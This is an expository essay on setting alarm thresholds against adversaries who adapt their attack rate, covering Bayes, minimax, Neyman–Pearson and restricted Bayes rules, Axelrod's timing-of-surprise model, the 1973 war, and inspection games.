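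*Evaluation of Classifiers* (Cárdenas and Baras, 2006) considers a poor detector that catches 75% of attacks but also flags half of all harmless events, and counts both kinds of error as equally bad. For any prior below 2/5, the operator makes the fewest errors by ignoring the alarms and never checking the logs. An attacker who knows this and controls the attack rate can make the operator wrong every time by always attacking. If the operator instead checks after four in five alarms, chosen at random, the error rate is 2/5 whatever the attack rate.

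Learning the prior helps the adversary only if it changes what he does. Suppose he knows the defender's costs and score distributions, but thinks her prior is equally likely to be 1/100 or 1/10,000. Attacking without knowing which earns him 0.06 on average. If he could learn the prior first, he would attack only when it was 1/10,000 and earn 0.40 on average, so the information is worth about 0.34 per opportunity. If he instead thought the prior was more than 54% likely to be 1/100, he would stay away unless he learned more, and a leaked document giving the prior as 1/10,000 would cause him to attack. But an adversary who already assumes that nobody is looking for attacks would learn nothing useful from the document.

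### Using a low prior and lowering it further

An adversary can exploit a low prior by attacking while it is low, pushing it lower, or saving his attack for when success is worth most.

Attacking while the prior is already low takes no patience and no deception. The defender may have arrived at 1/10,000 honestly, by counting attacks in years when few people wanted to attack her. The adversary only has to notice that the threshold is now high. (Human screeners who rarely see a real target also tend to miss more of them.)

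Pushing the prior lower costs the adversary something. One method is restraint, which works on a defender who estimates the prior from her own records. Suppose she starts at 1/1,000, gives that estimate the weight of 1,000 events, and lowers it as quiet events accumulate. It takes 9,000 quiet events to bring her down to 1/10,000. An adversary who had been attacking once in 1,000 events gives up nine attacks in that time. At 0.12 each, they would have earned him 1.08. Each later attack earns him 0.69 more than it would have at the start, so he needs at least two of them, before she raises the prior again, to come out ahead. Continuing to 1/100,000 would take another 90,000 quiet events and add only 0.18 per attack. Restraint therefore suits an adversary who wants a few valuable successes, or one who had no use for the earlier opportunities anyway. (Whether the defender should trust a quiet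 record at all depends on whether the adversary chooses when to break it.)

The other method is repeated harmless activity that looks like preparation for an attack. This weakens the evidence more than it lowers the prior. Suppose troops mass on a border before every invasion, and also in one peaceful month in 100. Massed troops then have a likelihood ratio of 100, and with a prior of 1/1,000 they raise the probability of invasion to about 9%. If the neighbour holds manoeuvres so often that troops mass in one peaceful month in ten, the likelihood ratio falls to 10 and massed troops raise the probability to only about 1%. Each unnecessary mobilisation also costs the defender money and may make it reluctant to order another.

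Manoeuvres that the neighbour holds purely for training reduce the value of the warning just as much as those it holds to deceive.

### Saving a surprise for high stakes

Some means of attack work only once, or stop working soon after the victim notices them. Axelrod (1979), in *The Rational Timing of Surprise*, treats double agents, cracked codes, spies, new weapons and sudden changes in standard procedures as resources of this kind. Using one risks revealing it, so its owner must decide which occasion is worth the risk. Britain's double agents in the Second World War earned Germany's trust by sending it largely harmless reports for years before misleading it about the 1944 Normandy landings.

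Axelrod illustrates the choice with a dice game in which each roll sets the stakes. His figures fit a game in which the player wins the number rolled, in dollars, when he uses his resource, pays half that when he holds back, and has an even chance of keeping the resource after each use. A player who uses the resource on every roll can expect to win $7 in all. Waiting for a two or more raises this to $7.80, and waiting for a three or more raises it to $8.25, the best he can do. With higher thresholds, he loses more by waiting than he gains from the higher stakes, so his expected total falls to $8 if he waits for at least a four and $6 if he waits for at least a five. If he waits for a six, he loses $3 on average.

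Axelrod proves that the best rule in his model is to use the resource when the stakes reach a certain threshold and otherwise hold it. He also shows that the best rule need not take this form in a broader class of models.

Axelrod and Iliev (2014), in *Timing of cyber conflict*, adapted the model to attacks on computers, where the resource is a way into a target's system. Two probabilities describe it. Persistence, u, is the chance that the resource will still work next year if its owner doesn't use it, and stealth, v, is the chance that it will still work if he does. Let h be the chance that the stakes reach his threshold in a given year, G the average stakes when they do, and d the value today of a dollar next year. The resource is then worth

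V = h · G / (1 − d · u + h · d · (u − v)).

Raising the threshold increases G but lowers h. Axelrod and Iliev set d at 0.9 and determine the stakes by rolling a die. When stealth is half of persistence and persistence is 0.1, the owner should use the resource at once, whatever the stakes, because it will probably be useless next year. With a persistence of 0.9 he should wait for at least a three, and with a persistence of 1 he should wait for at least a four. Greater stealth lowers the threshold. If persistence is 0.8 and stealth is 0.1, he should wait for at least a three, but if stealth is also 0.8, he loses nothing by using the resource every year.

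Rare, very large stakes make waiting more attractive. Axelrod and Iliev replace the numbers on the die with 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 to roughly represent international affairs, where a few events matter far more than the rest. With a persistence of 1 and a stealth of 0.5, the owner's best policy under the formula is to wait for a 16 or a 32, so he does nothing in two years out of three.

A clean record in those quiet years is weak evidence that an opponent is harmless. Suppose a defender thinks there is a 50% chance that her opponent has such a resource, and then sees ten years without an attack. If she ignores the stakes, she will reason that an opponent with the resource had only a 1.7% chance of staying quiet that long, and will lower her estimate to 1.7%. But if the stakes stayed below 16 in all ten years, he would have stayed quiet whether or not he had the resource, so her estimate should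 still be 50%. Axelrod and Iliev therefore warn defenders not to judge their vulnerability by what they see when stakes are low or moderate. Axelrod also suggests that leaders may be overconfident about predicting opponents just when the stakes become large.

A defender can respond by letting her threshold depend on the stakes. In the running example, suppose the loss from a miss is 1,000 on a critical day instead of the usual 100. The Bayes cut-off for that day is 2.15, which catches 44% of attacks even if the prior stays at 1/10,000. If she keeps the everyday cut-off of 3.30, she still misses 90% of attacks, and her expected loss per attack rises to about 900. For treaties, Axelrod mentions another response, which is to arrange the stages so that the stakes are roughly equal throughout and no single stage offers a special reason to cheat.

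Some attackers have no reason to wait. Axelrod and Iliev give the example of criminals who profit from stolen credit card details. The stakes hardly vary for them, so they do best to use what they have as early and for as long as possible. Growing trade in undisclosed software flaws also favours early use, because it raises the chance that someone else will find the same flaw and the target will fix it. But such flaws can last. Axelrod and Iliev cite a finding that researchers independently rediscovered only about 3–5% of the flaws found in two popular browsers over three years, which implies a persistence close to 1.

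Axelrod and Iliev also apply the model to real cases. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged centrifuges at an Iranian nuclear plant, relied on four undisclosed flaws, so its persistence was probably low. It was stealthy enough to escape detection for 17 months, and its makers had a pressing reason to delay Iran's programme, so under the model, prompt use was the best choice. When China halted exports of rare-earth minerals in 2010 during a dispute with Japan over a fishing captain, it used a threat that would have remained available for years. Japan released the captain within three days, but importing countries then invested in other suppliers. Axelrod and Iliev conclude that China would have done better to wait. They estimated persistence and stealth after the events, and they treat the case that doesn't fit as a mistake by the actor, so these cases illustrate the model without really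 testing it.

### The October 1973 war

Egypt and Syria surprised Israel by attacking on Yom Kippur, 6 October 1973. Brookings' *The fog of certainty* (2017) attributes the surprise largely to what Israelis call "the concept", a belief within Israeli intelligence that Arab states would not start a war they could not win. Since Israel had won overwhelmingly in 1967, the concept implied a low probability of attack. According to Brookings, Israeli analysts had enough indicators to give a warning but explained away those that did not fit the concept.

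On this account, the analysts misjudged what the adversary stood to gain. They assumed an Arab victory meant retaking by force the land lost in 1967, which Egypt could not do. Anwar Sadat, the Egyptian president, wanted only to seize some territory and hold it for a few days, because he expected the superpowers would then step in and force both sides to negotiate. He was willing to lose on the battlefield to get those negotiations. An estimate of his gain that counted only military victory would therefore have been far too low, even if every fact about the two armies was correct.

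Past behaviour also seemed to support a low prior. Jewish Virtual Library's *Israel Military Intelligence* recounts that Sadat declared 1971 the "Year of Decision" and then did not attack. He made more threats in 1972, and by 1973 Israeli intelligence thought his threats were empty. RIEAS, a research institute in Athens, points out that Egypt had also held military exercises for years, so another concentration of troops near the Suez Canal looked routine. Israel had raised its readiness in the spring of 1973, and no war followed. The alert may still have been necessary, because an alert that deters an attack looks like a false alarm afterwards.

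Egyptian observers warned American intelligence in May that Sadat was serious, and King Hussein of Jordan also gave a warning. Jewish Virtual Library's *NSA Review Of Intelligence Failures In The Yom Kippur War* describes an intern at the National Security Agency, the American signals intelligence service, who concluded in September that war was imminent. Some of her colleagues came to agree, but rules then barred the agency from issuing its own finished assessments. She briefed the CIA on 4 October, two days before the attack. The CIA was sceptical, and its Middle East expert thought Egypt was holding exercises as it had before. The rule against finished assessments had nothing to do with anyone's prior, so a lower threshold for alarm would not have removed it. The expert's answer is closer to the border example, in which earlier manoeuvres had made the same evidence less informative.

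Historians disagree about how much of this Egypt planned. Jewish Virtual Library lists Arab political and military deception as one cause of Israeli complacency. *Strategic Deception in 1973 War* says deception delayed Israel's response and contributed significantly to the initial surprise, but that the planning remains unclear because archival sources are lacking. Some writers think deception played only a minor part in Egypt's plans, while others see a highly skilled operation. Shalev (2010), in *Israel's Intelligence Assessment before the Yom Kippur War*, tries to separate deception from distraction. He headed the research branch of Israeli military intelligence in 1973, so he knew the assessments at first hand but was also explaining his own role in them.

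Sadat may have made his empty threats to dull Israel's reactions, or he may have meant them and then found that his army wasn't ready. Either way, the threats would have lowered Israel's estimate of the risk. His motive matters more for what a defender should do next, because an opponent who deliberately creates a misleading pattern will probably create another once the defender sees through the first.

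Some historians also doubt that "the concept" explains the surprise. Rezk, in *Re-evaluating the Yom Kippur ‘intelligence failure’*, uses declassified records and interviews to argue that British and American intelligence understood Sadat's intentions very well, and that misjudging Egypt's military capability mattered more. Her evidence concerns Britain and the United States, so it doesn't rule out that Israel misread his intentions. Jerusalem Strategic Tribune's *Was Groupthink Responsible for Israel’s Surprise in the 1973 War* traces the explanation to the Agranat Commission, the official Israeli inquiry, and questions whether it is right. Shlaim (1976), in *Failures in National Intelligence Estimates*, says the commission mainly blamed the director of military intelligence. Because the commission's task was to assign responsibility, it may have preferred an explanation that attributed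 a particular error to particular people.

The war is therefore good evidence that a low prior can survive much contrary evidence, but weaker evidence that an adversary deliberately arranged this. People also remember the war because the attack came. Analysts who dismissed Sadat's threats in 1971 and 1972 were right, and those threats have received much less study.

### When a low prior is safe

A low prior does no harm if nobody can exploit it. Suppose there is a 5% chance that an adversary exists who could attack in one event in 1,000. In the running example, he would add 0.081 per event to the defender's loss, so a 5% chance of him raises her expected loss by 0.004, to just under 0.014. If she lowered the cut-off to 2.00, her loss from false alarms alone would be about 0.023 per event. She would do better to keep the higher cut-off, even if the lower one stopped every attack.

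The adversary must also be capable of the attack and gain enough from it to justify the preparation. If preparing reduces his payoff by more than 0.81, a 90% chance of success is not enough to make the attack worthwhile. Capability is often easier to observe than intent, but Rezk's account of 1973 suggests that defenders can misjudge capability too.

To gain from knowing the prior, the adversary must be able to infer the defender's detection rule from it, or at least his chance of getting caught. If he overestimates her vigilance, he will pass up attacks that would have succeeded. If he underestimates it, he will attack when he shouldn't, and she will catch more of his attacks than he expected, but those that get through will still harm her.

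Finally, he must care about detection, but not too much. An adversary who would lose 10 if caught, instead of 1, has an expected payoff of −0.06 at the cut-off of 3.30, so he does not attack, even though nine attacks in ten would succeed. At the other extreme, detection may not deter an attacker at all. Cárdenas and Baras distinguish attackers who want to maximise the defender's losses from attackers with other aims, such as avoiding detection. With a prior of 1/100, the adversary in the running example does not attack, because he would lose 0.69 on average. A saboteur who cared only about the damage would attack anyway, since the defender loses about 16 on average from an attack and only 0.16 from a harmless event.

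## Choosing a threshold that does not rely on the attack rate

An adversary who controls how often he attacks can make any estimate of the attack rate wrong. The defender can therefore choose a threshold that depends less on the estimate, or not at all. The minimax and Neyman–Pearson rules do not use the estimate. The interval rule uses only a range of attack rates, and the restricted Bayes rule uses the estimate but limits the damage if it is wrong.

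### How the loss varies with the attack rate

Fix a cut-off, and let p stand for the attack rate that actually occurs. The defender's expected loss per event is

(1 − p) · C_FA · P_FA + p · C_miss · (1 − P_D).

The expected loss is a straight line in p, as *Minimax Classifier for Uncertain Costs* (2012) points out. At p = 0 it equals C_FA · P_FA, the expected loss on a harmless event, and at p = 1 it equals C_miss · (1 − P_D), the expected loss on an attack. For the cut-off of 3.30 in the running example, the line rises from 0.0005 to about 90. Lowering the cut-off raises the left end and lowers the right end.

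A defender who always knew the true attack rate and reset the cut-off to suit it would do better than one who kept any single cut-off. Her loss would follow a curve that rises from zero when there are no attacks to a peak of 0.68 when about 16% of events are attacks. It then falls back to zero when every event is an attack, because she would raise an alarm every time. The line for a Bayes cut-off touches this curve at the prior the defender assumed and lies above it everywhere else.

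Choosing a cut-off therefore means choosing one of these lines. The Bayes rule picks the line that is lowest at the assumed prior, no matter how steeply that line rises at higher attack rates.

### The minimax rule

The minimax rule is the one whose worst expected loss, over all attack rates, is smallest. A straight line is highest at one of its ends, so the worst loss is either the loss on a harmless event or the loss on an attack. Lowering the cut-off makes the first larger and the second smaller, so the best the defender can do is to make them equal:

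C_FA · P_FA = C_miss · (1 − P_D).

In the running example, the defender can find the cut-off by trial and error. At a cut-off of 0, she loses an average of 0.50 per harmless event and 2.28 per attack. At −1, she loses 0.84 and 0.13. The two losses are equal at a cut-off of about −0.47, where the detector flags 68% of harmless events and catches 99% of attacks. She then loses an average of about 0.68 per event, whatever the attack rate.

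The line for this cut-off is flat and touches the curve at its peak, so the minimax rule is also the Bayes rule for one prior, the attack rate at which the Bayes rule's expected loss is highest. Statisticians call this the least favourable prior. The defender can calculate it from the cut-off. The likelihood ratio at a score of −0.47 is about 0.053, and the Bayes rule gives that threshold when (1 − p)/(100p) = 0.053, so p is about 16%.

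*Deep Minimax Classifiers for Imbalanced Datasets* (2025) uses the same relationship to train classifiers when some classes are rare and their shares may change after training. No formula gives the answer in this case, so one part of the method finds the best classifier for a given prior and another finds the worst prior for a given classifier.

A rule can have equal average losses on harmless events and attacks without being minimax. Suppose the defender ignored the detector and raised an alarm on 100 events in every 101, chosen at random. Her average loss would be 0.99 on both harmless events and attacks, but by using the detector she can guarantee an average loss of at most 0.68. *Discrete Box-Constrained Minimax Classifier for Uncertain and Imbalanced Class Proportions* gives the missing condition that the rule must also be the Bayes rule for the least favourable prior.

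With minimax, the defender needs no estimate of the attack rate, and her guarantee doesn't depend on what the adversary knows or wants. She does need both score distributions and the ratio of the two losses. If a miss were only 10 times as bad as a false alarm, the minimax cut-off would be 0.25 and the detector would flag 40% of harmless events. If the losses were equal, the cut-off would be 1.00 and the detector would flag 16%. *Minimax Classifier for Uncertain Costs* says that a defender who is unsure of the losses can't simply apply the same method to them, even though priors and losses look interchangeable in the formula.

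### An intruder who chooses the attack rate

Cárdenas and colleagues include in their calculation an intruder who can set the attack rate anywhere between a lower and an upper limit. The defender chooses these limits according to how far she thinks the rate could differ from her estimate. They call it a "chosen-intrusion rate attack" when the intruder can choose any rate from 0 to 1.

Cárdenas and colleagues compare detectors by the lowest loss that each can guarantee against the intruder. The usual method is to buy the detector that can achieve the lowest expected loss at the estimated attack rate. A claim that the loss will be at most r is robust if no permitted choice by the intruder can make the loss exceed r.

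To find the smallest such r, they treat the problem as a zero-sum game, in which whatever the defender loses counts as the intruder's gain. Their lemma solves the game in four steps (leaving aside an allowance they make for an intruder who can also make the detector perform worse):

1. Find the Bayes setting for the lower limit of the attack rate, and the Bayes setting for the upper limit.
2. Find the setting at which a harmless event and an attack cost the same on average.
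3. If the equal-loss setting lies between the two Bayes settings, use it. The intruder's best reply is the attack rate for which that setting is the Bayes choice.
4. If it lies outside them, the intruder does best at one of the limits, so use the Bayes setting for that limit. It is the upper limit if, at the Bayes setting for that limit, an attack costs more than a harmless event.

When the intruder can choose any rate, the equal-loss setting always lies in between, and the lemma gives the minimax rule. In Cárdenas's dissertation, the defender picks her rule first, and the intruder sees it before choosing how often to attack.

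Their main example of a chosen-rate attack uses the poor detector mentioned earlier (P_D = 0.75, P_FA = 0.5). It comes from wireless networks in which each device relays data packets for its neighbours. A selfish device agrees to relay packets but then drops them to save its resources. A neighbouring device acts as a watchdog, listening for each packet to go out again. The watchdog may hear nothing from an honest device because two transmissions collided or the device moved out of range. It may also miss a dishonest device, for instance when devices collude or drop only some packets.

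The network operator runs a trial to decide whether the watchdogs are worth keeping. The owners of the selfish devices want the trial to fail, so they want as many wrong reports as possible. That makes the zero-sum assumption unusually realistic here. The operator counts both kinds of error equally and can accuse a device never, always, or only when the watchdog hears nothing.

| Operator's rule | Error rate if no packets are dropped | Error rate if 2/5 are dropped | Error rate if all are dropped |
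|---|---|---|---|
| Never accuse | 0 | 2/5 | 1 |
| Follow the watchdog | 1/2 | 2/5 | 1/4 |
| Always accuse | 1 | 3/5 | 0 |
| Follow the watchdog 4 times in 5, otherwise don't accuse | 2/5 | 2/5 | 2/5 |

Never accusing anyone is the best rule when the prior is below 2/5, but the worst if the selfish devices respond by dropping every packet. Always following the watchdog is safer, with an error rate of at most 1/2, and randomising is even safer.

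To derive the last row, suppose she follows the watchdog with probability q and otherwise makes no accusation. If every device is honest, she errs with probability q · P_FA, or 0.5q. If every device cheats, she errs with probability 1 − q · P_D, or 1 − 0.75q. The two are equal when q = 1/(P_FA + P_D) = 4/5, and the error rate is then 2/5 at every attack rate. She can't guarantee a lower rate, because no rule has an error rate below 2/5 when the selfish devices drop 2/5 of packets.

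The operator has to randomise because the watchdog gives only a yes or a no. It has one useful point on the ROC graph. Mixing it with "never accuse" lets her reach any point on the straight line between that point and the no-alarm corner. In the running example the score varies continuously, so the defender can reach the equal-loss setting by moving the cut-off instead. The operator can reveal that she follows the watchdog with probability 4/5, but she must keep each draw secret. If she ignored the watchdog every fifth day, a selfish device with access to the schedule would cheat only on those days.

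The guarantee comes with many more errors when the devices are mostly honest. If only 1% of packets go missing, an operator who uses the robust rule is wrong 40% of the time, compared with 1% for an operator who never accuses anyone.

### Whether minimax is too pessimistic

Few defenders could tolerate a detector that flags 68% of harmless events. Over a million events in the running example, the minimax rule has a loss of about 680,000, compared with 9,515 for the Bayes rule if the prior of 1/10,000 is right. The minimax rule has the lower loss only if more than about 1 event in 133 is an attack, which is 75 times the prior. The adversary who can attack in only one event in 1,000 could not reach that rate.

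The attacker may also not want to attack at the rate that hurts the defender most, which is what the least favourable prior of 16% assumes. In the running example, he loses 1 whenever the defender catches him, so if she caught 99% of attacks, he would lose nearly 1 per attempt on average. He would stay away, and she would still have to deal with 680,000 false alarms per million events.

Cárdenas and colleagues accept that a defender who prepares for a worst case that never happens may end up with a poor setting. Cárdenas says of his results more generally that at worst they can look like pessimistic decisions based on risk aversion. (In a small experiment on computer logs, he and his colleagues found that a cautious setting was also cheaper in use, but there the caution lay in assuming a weaker detector, not more attacks.)

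The minimax rule flags many harmless events partly because the detector doesn't separate them well from attacks, and a different rule won't change that. If attacks scored 4 on average instead of 2, the minimax rule would flag only 15% of harmless events. With the current detector, the lowest loss per event that any cut-off can guarantee is 0.68, compared with a guaranteed maximum of 1 if the defender raises an alarm on everything.

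A different way of choosing the threshold can help with the remaining problems, which come from guarding against every attack rate from 0 to 1. *Minimax Regret Classifier for Imprecise Class Distributions* (Alaiz-Rodríguez, Guerrero-Curieses and Cid-Sueiro, 2007) minimizes the worst-case regret, where regret is the extra loss compared with the best rule for the attack rate that occurs. A defender can also rule out attack rates she considers impossible, or follow her prior while limiting the loss she would suffer if it were wrong.

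### Limiting false alarms with the Neyman–Pearson rule

A defender who distrusts her prior may also find it hard to put a figure on a missed attack. The Neyman–Pearson rule needs neither. She sets the highest false alarm probability she can accept, written α, and chooses the rule that catches the most attacks within it:

maximise P_D subject to P_FA ≤ α.

The detector again raises an alarm when the likelihood ratio exceeds a threshold. Cárdenas notes that a test of this form is best both for minimising expected loss and for minimising misses under a limit on false alarms. Only the threshold differs between the two goals. In the running example, the threshold for the second goal is the score that harmless events exceed with probability α.

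Suppose the defender's staff can investigate 10,000 false alarms per million events. Then α is 1%, the cut-off is 2.33, and the detector catches 37% of attacks. If they could investigate only 1,000, the cut-off would be 3.09 and the detector would catch 14%. If they could investigate 50,000, the cut-off would be 1.64 and the detector would catch 64%.

This rule is attractive because the defender can base the limit on something she can count, such as hours of staff time, and has plenty of harmless events to learn from when estimating how such events score. In the running example, she can set the cut-off without knowing the average score of an attack, as long as she knows that higher scores point more strongly to an attack. She does need that average to work out how many attacks she will catch.

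The rule does not limit how many attacks are missed. If harmless traffic doubles and the number of staff stays the same, α has to fall from 1% to 0.5%, and the share of attacks caught drops from 37% to 28%. The adversary gains without doing anything, and the defender may not notice because her staff are as busy as before.

A fixed α also implies an attack rate. With the losses in the running example, a limit of 1% gives the same cut-off as the Bayes rule with a prior of about 1/1,420, and a limit of 0.1% gives the same cut-off as a prior of about 1/6,500. A defender who adopts 0.1% because it is customary therefore makes the same decisions as one who uses the Bayes rule and estimates the attack rate at about 1/6,500.

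### Minimax over a range of attack rates

The interval rule keeps the worst-case approach but considers only the attack rates that the defender can't rule out. She sets a lower and an upper limit on the attack rate, then chooses the threshold with the smallest worst-case expected loss within that range.

Suppose the defender thinks the true attack rate lies between 1/10,000 and 1/1,000. The Bayes cut-off is 3.30 at the lower rate and 2.15 at the higher one, and the equal-loss cut-off of −0.47 is far below both. At 2.15, the average loss is 0.016 for a harmless event and 56 for an attack, so the intruder does best by attacking at the higher rate. By the lemma, the defender should therefore use 2.15, which flags 1.6% of harmless events and catches 44% of attacks.

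Her loss per event is 0.072 if the attack rate is at the top of the range and 0.021 if it is at the bottom. With the original cut-off of 3.30, the losses are 0.091 and 0.0095. She has accepted a larger loss when attacks are least frequent to get a smaller one when the adversary attacks as often as he can.

The lower limit had no effect on the result, because the loss rises with the attack rate for any cut-off above −0.47. The defender would have chosen 2.15 even if the lower limit had been zero. As long as the upper limit is below the least favourable prior of 16%, the interval rule is the Bayes rule for the highest attack rate she can't exclude. If the range includes 16%, the interval rule becomes the minimax rule. Cárdenas and colleagues say that the upper limit will determine the cut-off in most practical cases.

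The worst combination is harder to find when there are several kinds of event, each with its own range. Gilet, Barbosa and Fillatre (2020), in *Minimax Classifier with Box Constraint on the Priors*, study a medical case where experts supply lower and upper bounds for the share of each class. In *Box-Constrained Optimization for Minimax Supervised Learning* (2021), they describe a procedure that searches within those bounds for the least favourable combination and uses the best rule for it. The same approach would suit a defender who faces several types of attack and has a different upper bound for the rate of each.

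The defender can set a more reliable upper limit on the attack rate by counting the adversary's opportunities than by counting past attacks, which would make her depend on her records again. The adversary can't attack more often than he has the chance to, so if one event in 1,000 gives him an opening, the upper limit is 1/1,000 whatever he intends. In the earlier case of mixed indiscriminate and watchful attackers, the upper limit is 109 per 100,000, so the interval rule gives a cut-off of 2.11.

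If she sets the limit too low, the guarantee no longer holds. If 1% of events turn out to be attacks, her loss with a cut-off of 2.15 would be 0.58 per event, compared with 0.32 for the best cut-off at that rate. The original cut-off of 3.30 would still be worse, with a loss of 0.90.

### The restricted Bayes rule

A defender with good records may be reluctant to give up a prior that has served her well. Hodges and Lehmann (1952), in *The use of Previous Experience in Reaching Statistical Decisions*, proposed a compromise for people in this position. They modified the minimax theory of the statistician Abraham Wald by considering only rules whose worst expected loss exceeds the minimax loss by no more than a set amount. Among those rules, the defender picks the one with the lowest expected loss under her prior:

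minimise the expected loss at prior p, subject to a worst-case expected loss of at most L.

In the running example, the worst case for any reasonable cut-off is an attack. The ordinary Bayes rule leaves the defender with an expected loss of 90 on each attack. Suppose she will accept at most 50. Since a miss carries a loss of 100, she must catch at least half of all attacks, so the cut-off can be no higher than 2.00. A lower cut-off would add false alarms and raise her expected loss under her prior, so she chooses 2.00. The detector then flags 2.3% of harmless events and catches 50% of attacks.

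If her prior is right, she now loses 0.028 per event instead of 0.0095. She accepts the extra loss of 0.018 in exchange for protection, and it rises quickly as she demands more. The table shows how much she would lose under different limits.

| Limit on the expected loss from an attack | Cut-off | Share of attacks caught | Loss per event if the prior is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (Bayes rule) | 3.30 | 9.6% | 0.0095 |
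| 70 | 2.52 | 30% | 0.013 |
| 50 | 2.00 | 50% | 0.028 |
| 30 | 1.48 | 70% | 0.073 |
| 10 | 0.72 | 90% | 0.24 |
| 0.68 (minimax rule) | −0.47 | 99% | 0.68 |

The first reduction, from 90 to 70, adds only about 0.003 to the cost per event, while the reduction from 30 to 10 adds about 50 times as much. A defender who starts with the minimax rule and finds its cost too high can move up the table until the cost is acceptable.

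The limit can also be understood in terms of the defender's doubt about her prior. *Robustifying Empirical Bayes* (2026) explains that the restricted Bayes rule is equivalent to a minimax rule over a set of priors, each of which gives weight 1 − ε to the defender's own prior and weight ε to any other distribution. The smaller ε is, the more she trusts her estimate.

For the limit of 50 in the running example, ε is about 1/800. In the worst case, all of that weight goes on an attack, which raises the effective prior from 1/10,000 to about 1/740 and gives a Bayes cut-off of 2.00. So a defender who is 99.9% sure of her prior, but allows that the remaining 0.1% could mean certain attack, should use a cut-off close to 2. This is an extreme form of doubt, since few people who question an estimate of 1/10,000 think the true figure might be 1, but it shows that a little distrust can move a threshold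 that depends on a very small prior.

When the only hypotheses are harmless and attack, these mixed priors form an interval from just under 1/10,000 to 1/740. The restricted Bayes rule is therefore an interval rule in which the defender sets the upper limit indirectly, by stating the largest loss per attack she can bear. This suits a defender who has no idea how often an adversary could attack but knows how large a loss her organisation could survive.

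She could limit false alarms instead. *Robust incorporation of historical information with known type I error rate inflation* (2022) adapts Hodges and Lehmann's theorem in this way for statistical tests that draw on earlier data (a "type I error" is a false alarm). This limit protects against a prior that is too high, which matters more to a defender who has recently suffered an attack and now overestimates the chance of another.

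### Comparing the rules

The next table puts the rules side by side in the running example, with the Neyman–Pearson limit at 1%.

| Rule | Cut-off | False alarm probability | Detection probability | Loss per event if 1 in 10,000 is an attack | Loss per event if 1 in 1,000 is an attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayes | 3.30 | 0.05% | 9.6% | 0.0095 | 0.091 |
| Neyman–Pearson | 2.33 | 1% | 37% | 0.016 | 0.073 |
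| Interval | 2.15 | 1.6% | 44% | 0.021 | 0.072 |
| Restricted Bayes | 2.00 | 2.3% | 50% | 0.028 | 0.073 |
| Minimax | −0.47 | 68% | 99% | 0.68 | 0.68 |

At an attack rate of 1 in 1,000, the three middle rules have almost the same expected loss, because small changes near the best cut-off make little difference. At 1 in 10,000 they differ more, and the higher cut-offs do better. The restricted Bayes rule has a lower expected loss than the ordinary Bayes rule once attacks exceed about 1 event in 1,800, and the interval rule does once they exceed about 1 in 2,250. An adversary would only have to raise his rate to about five times the defender's estimate for either rule to do better than the ordinary Bayes rule. Minimax does better than the restricted Bayes rule only when more than 1 event in 76 is an attack.

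The choice therefore depends mostly on what the defender knows. If she can count the adversary's opportunities, she can use the interval rule to turn that count into a cut-off. If she can't, but knows how large a loss she could bear, she can use the restricted Bayes rule. If the only firm figure she has is the size of her staff, Neyman–Pearson is the natural choice, provided she also checks how many attacks she will miss. Minimax makes sense where an opponent can set the attack rate to almost anything and gains by causing errors, as in the watchdog trial.

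All these rules assume that the cut-off does not affect the attack rate or the range it can fall in. But at a cut-off of 2.00, the adversary in the running example gains nothing on average by attacking, so the defender may face fewer attacks than any of these calculations assume.

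## Setting the alarm rate when attackers respond to incentives

A defender who understands what an adversary stands to gain and lose can calculate how often the adversary will attack, instead of estimating it. Game theorists do this with inspection games, in which an inspector with limited resources checks whether someone is following a rule they would profit from breaking. *Inspection Games over Time* (Avenhaus and Krieger, 2020) distinguishes these games from quality control and accident prevention, where nobody acts strategically. Serious work on them began in the early 1960s, when the US arms control agency commissioned studies of how to verify treaties. Later applications include tax audits, customs checks and pollution limits.

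### Fare dodgers and ticket inspectors

The simplest example comes from public transport in Munich, where the city treasurer complained in 1997 that fines covered only about half the cost of ticket inspectors. Avenhaus (2004), in *Applications of Inspection Games*, points out that a lone inspector would collect plenty of fines because few passengers would buy tickets. If inspectors checked everyone, everyone would buy a ticket, and no fines would cover the inspectors' wages. He asks how many passengers they should check.

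Let f be the fare, b the fine and e the cost of checking one passenger, with both f and e smaller than b.

| | Passenger pays the fare | Passenger dodges |
|---|---|---|
| Inspector checks | Company gets f − e; passenger pays f | Company gets b − e; passenger pays b |
| Inspector doesn't check | Company gets f; passenger pays f | Company gets 0; passenger pays 0 |

As in the check-or-pass game in the first section, no pair of fixed choices is stable, so both sides randomise. If inspectors check a share p of passengers and the fine is b, a dodger pays p · b on average. Passengers are indifferent between dodging and paying the fare f when p · b = f, so in equilibrium inspectors check a share f/b of passengers. The company is indifferent about checking when the average fine collected per check equals the cost of a check, e, so the equilibrium share of dodgers is e/b.

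With a fare of €3, a fine of €60 and a cost of €1.50 per check (invented figures), inspectors check 5% of passengers and 2.5% of passengers dodge. Each side's rate depends on the other side's payoffs. If the company halves the cost of a check, it still checks 5% of passengers, but the share of dodgers falls to 1.25%. If it instead raises the fare to €4, it has to check 6.7% of passengers, and the share of dodgers stays at 2.5%.

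In this equilibrium, fines exactly cover the cost of the inspectors. Avenhaus says that Munich's control rate was close to f/b, yet the fines brought in only half the cost. Inspectors were therefore finding half as many dodgers per check as the formula predicts. He suggests that habitual dodgers recognised the inspectors and got away, and that the inspectors gave too little attention to differences in when and how often passengers travel. Another possibility is that many passengers pay because they think they should, a motive that Avenhaus deliberately leaves out. He finds that passengers who forget to carry their monthly ticket make little difference to the results.

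*Inspection and crime prevention* (2013) allows for checks that sometimes fail to catch an offender. If inspectors caught only half the dodgers they checked, the company in the invented example would have to check 10% of passengers instead of 5%, and the share of dodgers would double to 5%. This case is still simpler than the defender's problem, because the inspectors never fine a passenger who has paid.

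### When alarms can be false

*Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir, 1995) treats inspection in general as a statistical test in which the inspected party decides which hypothesis is true. Its most detailed example is the accounting for nuclear material at plants that the International Atomic Energy Agency inspects. The inspector adds what came in to the opening stock, subtracts what went out, and compares the result with the stock present. The difference, called "material unaccounted for", is rarely zero even when no material has been diverted, because measurements contain errors.

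*Game Theoretical Analysis of Material Accountancy* (Avenhaus and Zamir, 1994) assumes that the difference follows a normal distribution, with a mean of zero if the plant's operator is honest and a higher mean if he has diverted material. The inspector raises an alarm when the difference exceeds a threshold. If a diversion is twice the standard deviation of the measurement error, the test is the same as the detector in the running example.

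The table gives the payoffs, with the inspector's first. We scale them so that the inspector loses 1 and the operator gains 1 from an undetected diversion.

| | Operator is honest | Operator diverts material |
|---|---|---|
| No alarm | 0, 0 | −1, 1 |
| Alarm | −e, −h | −a, −b |

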